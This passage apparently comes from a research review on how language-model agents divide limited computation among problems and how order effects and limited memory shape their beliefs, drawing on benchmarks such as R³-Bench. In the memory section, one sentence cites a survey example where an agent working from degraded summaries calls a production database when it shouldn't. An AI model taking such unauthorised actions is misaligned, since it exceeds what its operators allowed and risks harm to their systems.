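A shared budget comes closer to a price on computation, since tokens an agent uses on one problem are no longer available for the next. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems, three easy, two medium and one hard. They defined difficulty by how much three reference models wrote without a budget. There were 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. In one setting, the budget was a number of output tokens. In the other, the model could run commands and code, and the budget was a number of actions, with a running count of how many were left. Each model got either 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit.

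To find out what a model could have achieved, Wang and colleagues also ran it on each problem alone at several budget levels, five times per level. This is close to the experiment proposed in the persistence study. They then calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six for three of the models, with tools and the tight budget, followed by the number under the best division:

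| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.48 / 5.28 | 2.60 / 4.90 | 4.36 / 5.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.64 / 4.96 | 1.92 / 2.00 | 1.80 / 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.46 / 4.46 | 2.24 / 3.56 | 3.77 / 3.88 |

Across all six main models, both settings and both budgets, the best division did better than the model in 71 of 72 cases and equally well in the other. But no real agent could match it, because the calculation uses the results of attempts the agent hasn't made yet. Luck also raises its score, since the calculation tends to select budget levels at which the model happened to do well in five tries.

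Wang and colleagues also calculated how well the models would have done by splitting their tokens equally among the problems. With the looser budget and no tools, the equal split beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). But they counted a problem as solved under the equal split if any of the separate attempts solved it within a sixth of the budget. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time, so this comparison unfairly favors the equal split.

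The order of the problems provides more convincing evidence of poor allocation. Wang and colleagues randomised it, so the first problem was no more valuable than the last. Yet without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. An equal share of the output would be 17% per problem. Depending on the model, the first problem took 17% to 24% under the looser budget and 21% to 53% under the tight one. An agent that spent tokens where they gained the most would respond to a tighter budget by moving them to the problems it could solve quickly. Most of these models instead spent a larger share on whichever problem came first.

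The models adapted somewhat to a smaller budget. If a model used its whole budget and gave the first problem 20% of the larger budget and 50% of the smaller one, the amount it used on that problem fell from 16% to 10% of the total it used when it had no limit. That is a cut of more than a third, but the budget fell by three quarters.

Two further measures describe how the models worked. Coverage is the share of problems on which a model did some visible, substantive work. A strategy update is a change of approach in response to something new, and it counts as resource-rational if it also takes account of the remaining budget. Five of the six models covered more than half the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a rate of resource-rational updates above 50%. When given tools, four of the models made a substantive update in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 made none.

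The zero for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and the annotators could judge only what they saw. GPT-5.5 also did well in some contests without any visible update. With tools and the looser budget, it solved 4.72 abstract problems, compared with 5.24 under the best division. A model that starts with a sensible plan may not need to change it much.

When the models missed problems they could have solved within the budget, the main reason depended on how tight the budget was. Under the tight budget, the most common reason was that they had used it on other problems, which explained 66% of GPT-5.5's misses and 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Under the looser budget, four of the six models most often missed a problem because they stopped partway through it. So the same models can persist too long on one problem and give up too early on another, which is hard to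 reconcile with a general tendency to overthink.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve how three models allocated their actions with a simple rule that made them look at every problem before taking a second action on any. The rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also helped the other two models in programming, but it lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48. Running a program's tests shows whether more work is likely to help, whereas a brief look at an abstract puzzle may use up an action and reveal very little.

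### What a token count leaves out

Most of these studies measure computation in tokens. But models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than one from a small model, so comparisons are safest within a single model. Hu and colleagues counted characters instead, which avoids the differences in how models divide text but not the differences in arithmetic.

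Some tokens also contribute little to the answer. For *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at the AI company Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model had settled on an answer. Models often kept writing out reasoning after that point, and stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

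These steps waste money for anyone who pays by the token. They also mean that a long trace may contain a short calculation followed by a lot of text, which matters to anyone studying how models allocate computation. A short trace can also follow a lot of computation, since a model does some of its work inside the network before it writes anything. Hu and Wang suggest that how deeply the network processes each token might be a better measure of effort than the number of tokens. Finding out whether extra tokens help still requires changing their number and measuring the effect on accuracy.

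The gpt-oss experiments in the dispute, the effort study, the persistence study and the puzzle study all used open-weight models, partly because researchers can read those models' full reasoning. R³-Bench is this section's main evidence on recent commercial models. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but higher scores on ordinary tests wouldn't show that those models allocate computation better. Among the models in R³-Bench, a general capability index built from more than fifty benchmarks didn't predict how much of its potential a model lost to poor allocation.

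## Limited memory and order effects in language-model agents

Wilson's agent gives too much weight to early evidence because it has only a few memory states and rarely leaves the two extreme ones. Language models also reach different conclusions depending on the order of the evidence, but Wilson's model can explain this only when language models are short of memory, which is often not the case.

### When an agent runs short of memory

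A language model's context is the text it can read while it writes: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools it has used. A model with a thousand witness reports in its context can reread them all, so it doesn't lack memory states in Wilson's sense.

A language model's context has a maximum length, and long contexts take a lot of computation to process. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, an agent can replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, and later summarise that summary along with newer text. In the survey's example, an agent that handles 50 interactions a day has, after a week, compressed 350 turns through at least three rounds of summarising. The remaining account is generic and fails in unusual cases, and the agent calls a production database when it shouldn't. The survey recommends also keeping the raw records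 outside the context, so that the agent can look things up, though it usually brings only a small part of them back into its context.

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested a design that works much like an automaton. At each step, the model reads its previous summary and the latest result, writes a new summary, and then chooses an act based only on the new summary. The summary is the memory state, and the model determines how the state changes and which act to take in each state. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent's belief averages over every history that could have produced the same summary. The same is true of Wilson's agent in each memory state.

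However, an agent that works from summaries has far more possible states than the handful in Wilson's examples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible summaries of 100 tokens. Tracking which side leads, and by how much, over 1,000 witnesses takes at most 2,001 states, and a summary can do it with one short number. The agent therefore runs short of states only if it doesn't write down that number.

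*Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed and discards the possibility that it is only limiting requests temporarily. If the agent later records that the service works, the next temporary error changes the entry back to "failed". However much room the agent has for other notes, this entry can record only that the service works or that it has failed.

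### How models combine a sequence of evidence

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. (Robert C. Wilson is not the Andrea Wilson of the automaton model.) The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. A running tally solves the task, and every letter should count equally. After the last letter, each model answered twice from the same conversation, once directly and once after reasoning. Xue and colleagues then estimated how much a letter in each position influenced the answer.

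When the models answered without reasoning, their answers depended mostly on the last few letters, slightly on the first, and very little on the rest. These answers scored about as well as giving each option a 50% chance. After reasoning, the models did better and gave nearly equal weight to every position. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back over the letters and wrote down counts. The length of the reasoning grew with the number of letters and depended much less on how close the counts were. A model has to repeat this computation every time it recounts. When the models played ten games in a row without reasoning, and learned after each game whether they had been right, they became more confident and less accurate, and relied even more on the last letter.

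Limited memory doesn't easily explain the direct answers, because all the letters were still in the context. Reasoning gave the models more steps in which to count the letters, but no new evidence. A penalty or limit on computation therefore describes this order effect better than a limit on memory. Xue and colleagues leave open whether the models had already formed a count internally and failed to use it. The models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, so larger ones may be able to count without reasoning.

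In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, roughly as often as the best language model.

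A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right after the same presses. In eight models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor button choices by 3.0.

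They also fitted a memory parameter, β, to each player's choices. When β is 0, all evidence counts equally, as it does for a Bayesian. When β is positive, the player is forgetful, and evidence from s rounds ago has weight e^(−βs). With a β of 0.1, for example, evidence from ten rounds ago counts 37% as much as the latest evidence. When β is negative, the player is stubborn, and evidence from round u has weight e^(β(u−1)), so the first round counts most. With a β of −0.1, evidence from the eleventh round counts 37% as much as evidence from the first.

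The best players had values near zero, while many weak models were strongly stubborn or forgetful, though the estimates are unreliable for models that chose almost at random. More reasoning usually moved a model's value towards zero. In one game that Guiomar and colleagues examined closely, the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh round and button A after that. gpt-oss-20b switched to A at high reasoning effort but stayed with C to the end at low effort.

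At low reasoning effort, the model behaved like Wilson's agent in an end state. But the experimenters varied how much the model reasoned, not how much it could store, so a shortage of memory states doesn't explain the difference.

### Other sources of order effects

Order effects in language models vary a great deal, whereas one might expect similar effects in similar tasks if models were short of memory in the same way everywhere. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured what came first, but the effect was about five times as large in some conditions as in others. In the counting task, however, two small versions of Gemma 4 were among the seven models that favoured the last letters on average. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models making repeated choices mostly followed the latest outcome, whereas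 people drew on a longer stretch of experience.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to sixteen experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis. The models showed order effects and updated too much on each result. Wilson's agent also overreacts to its first signals. But training one model with a score that rewards accurate probabilities brought its updates close to the right size without giving it more memory, so the overreaction probably came from training rather than limited memory.

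An item's position in the input can also matter for reasons unrelated to evidence. Most language models use a causal mask, which, as MIT News explains, lets each word draw only on the words before it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a network that produces each item from the ones before it recalled the start of a list best. T5, which reads its input in both directions, showed no such preference. The paper links better recall of recent items to how often the training data requires models to retrieve them. Favouring recent text may then be a good adaptation to the training data, but it isn't a response to a lack of memory. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found preferences for certain positions even in sequences of random tokens, where there is nothing to form a belief about.

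The Mamba model is closer to Wilson's agent because it compresses everything it reads into a fixed-size state. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba recalls the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. But the models in the counting task also neglected the middle, even though they still had access to every letter, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a model has limited memory.

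Models can also resist contrary evidence because they have seen their own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a version of Gemma 3 about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when that answer was visible. Seeing more of its history thus made the model more stubborn, whereas Wilson's explanation attributes stubbornness to too little memory. The model also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule recommends, while Wilson's agent gives it less weight when in an end state.

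In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths examined whether order effects depend on asking for a judgement during the evidence or only at the end, and found that many models differ from people. Timing may matter partly because a language model's answer becomes part of the text it reads next, whereas asking Wilson's agent for his opinion halfway through doesn't change his memory state.

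Emura and Sugawara (2026) come closer to testing limited resources in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, where they mixed sums into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". When GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also had to solve the sums, they were more likely to misread such sentences as saying something plausible, so their expectations had more influence on how they read them. Four other models misread the sentences about as often when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, which suggests that the added text alone was enough to confuse them.

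### Summaries compared with full records

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly models hold a belief when given the full evidence or a summary. They gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, which are equivalent for a Bayesian. They then added 16 new tosses and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how much weight it gave the old evidence, measured in new tosses.

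If half of the first 64 coin tosses were heads and 12 of the next 16 were, the estimated chance of heads should move from 50% to 55%. Nine open-weight models treated a list of the first 64 tosses as if it contained between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary of them as if it covered between 9 and 151. An agent that treated the 64 tosses as 9 would move to 66%, and one that treated them as 151 would move to only 52%. So a summary can make a model give later tosses either too much or too little weight. Larger models weren't consistently better, and the same model could give the summary a different weight when the question changed.

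The smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether it reported a total of 8 or 64. Wilson's agent also acts as if it had received a fixed number of signals, but it lacks the memory to store the real number, whereas the summary gave these models that number. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts and added the new tosses. They then gave the old evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether it came as a summary or a list. Among newer commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both about correctly, although Opus 5.5 always reasons first.

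Lidayan and colleagues tested agents on word and number puzzles, guessing games and customer service, giving them either the full history or only a summary of it. With only a summary, success rates fell by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistakes in a summary carried over into later ones, but the models corrected themselves when a new result contradicted the summary.

That does not look like a sticky end state. However, the feedback in word and number puzzles is never wrong, so one contradiction proves that the summary contains a mistake. Wilson's agent ignores contrary signals because any one of them may be misleading, so a test of her explanation needs evidence that is sometimes wrong.

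### Shrinking the memory

The most direct test is to reduce an agent's memory, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the agent gets stuck more easily. For signals that are right 60% of the time, in a run of about a thousand signals on average, direct calculation gives these figures for Wilson's best automaton:

| Memory states | Average signals before first reaching an end | Chance that it is the wrong end | Chance of stepping back after a contrary signal |
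|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 31% | 4% |
| 7 | 8.1 | 23% | 4% |

An agent with fewer memory states reaches an end state sooner and is more often at the wrong one, but the end states are no harder to leave. An experimenter should therefore measure how much evidence it takes for the agent to get stuck.

Suppose an agent receives three signals for one side and then three for the other. An agent with nine states moves three steps up from the middle and three steps back, so the order makes no difference. An agent with seven states reaches the last state after the first three signals, and there is an 88% chance that it is still there after the three opposing signals. If limited memory is the cause, the order effect should appear when the number of states drops from nine to seven.

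To run this experiment on a language model, the experimenter must stop the model from keeping a written count. She could show it each report in a fresh context and let it carry forward only a number from 1 to 7. Every report then appears in the same place, so the model's bias towards certain positions can't favour early reports. She should also give the same reports to a model that keeps them all in its context, to measure the order effect without the memory limit.

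A language model might rarely abandon a strong opinion because it learned from human writing that people rarely do. To check this, an experimenter can vary how many reports she tells the model to expect. If the run is a hundred times as long, Wilson's agent should move back from an extreme memory state about a tenth as often. There is no obvious reason for a habit learned from human writing to change in this way. The model may need practice to find a good rule, so failure on the first attempt would show only that it doesn't use a small memory well without training.

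No published study appears to have run this test. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) varied an agent's memory from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and found little effect on measures such as how often it reached its goals, partly because the agent retrieved only a limited part of its memory at a time. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) varied memory from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and measured accuracy. These measures can't show whether early evidence counted for more than late evidence, and even 2,000 tokens are more than enough to store a tally of the evidence. Li and colleagues came closest because they measured resistance to new evidence directly, but they varied the form in which the model received the old evidence rather than the number of memory states available to store it.
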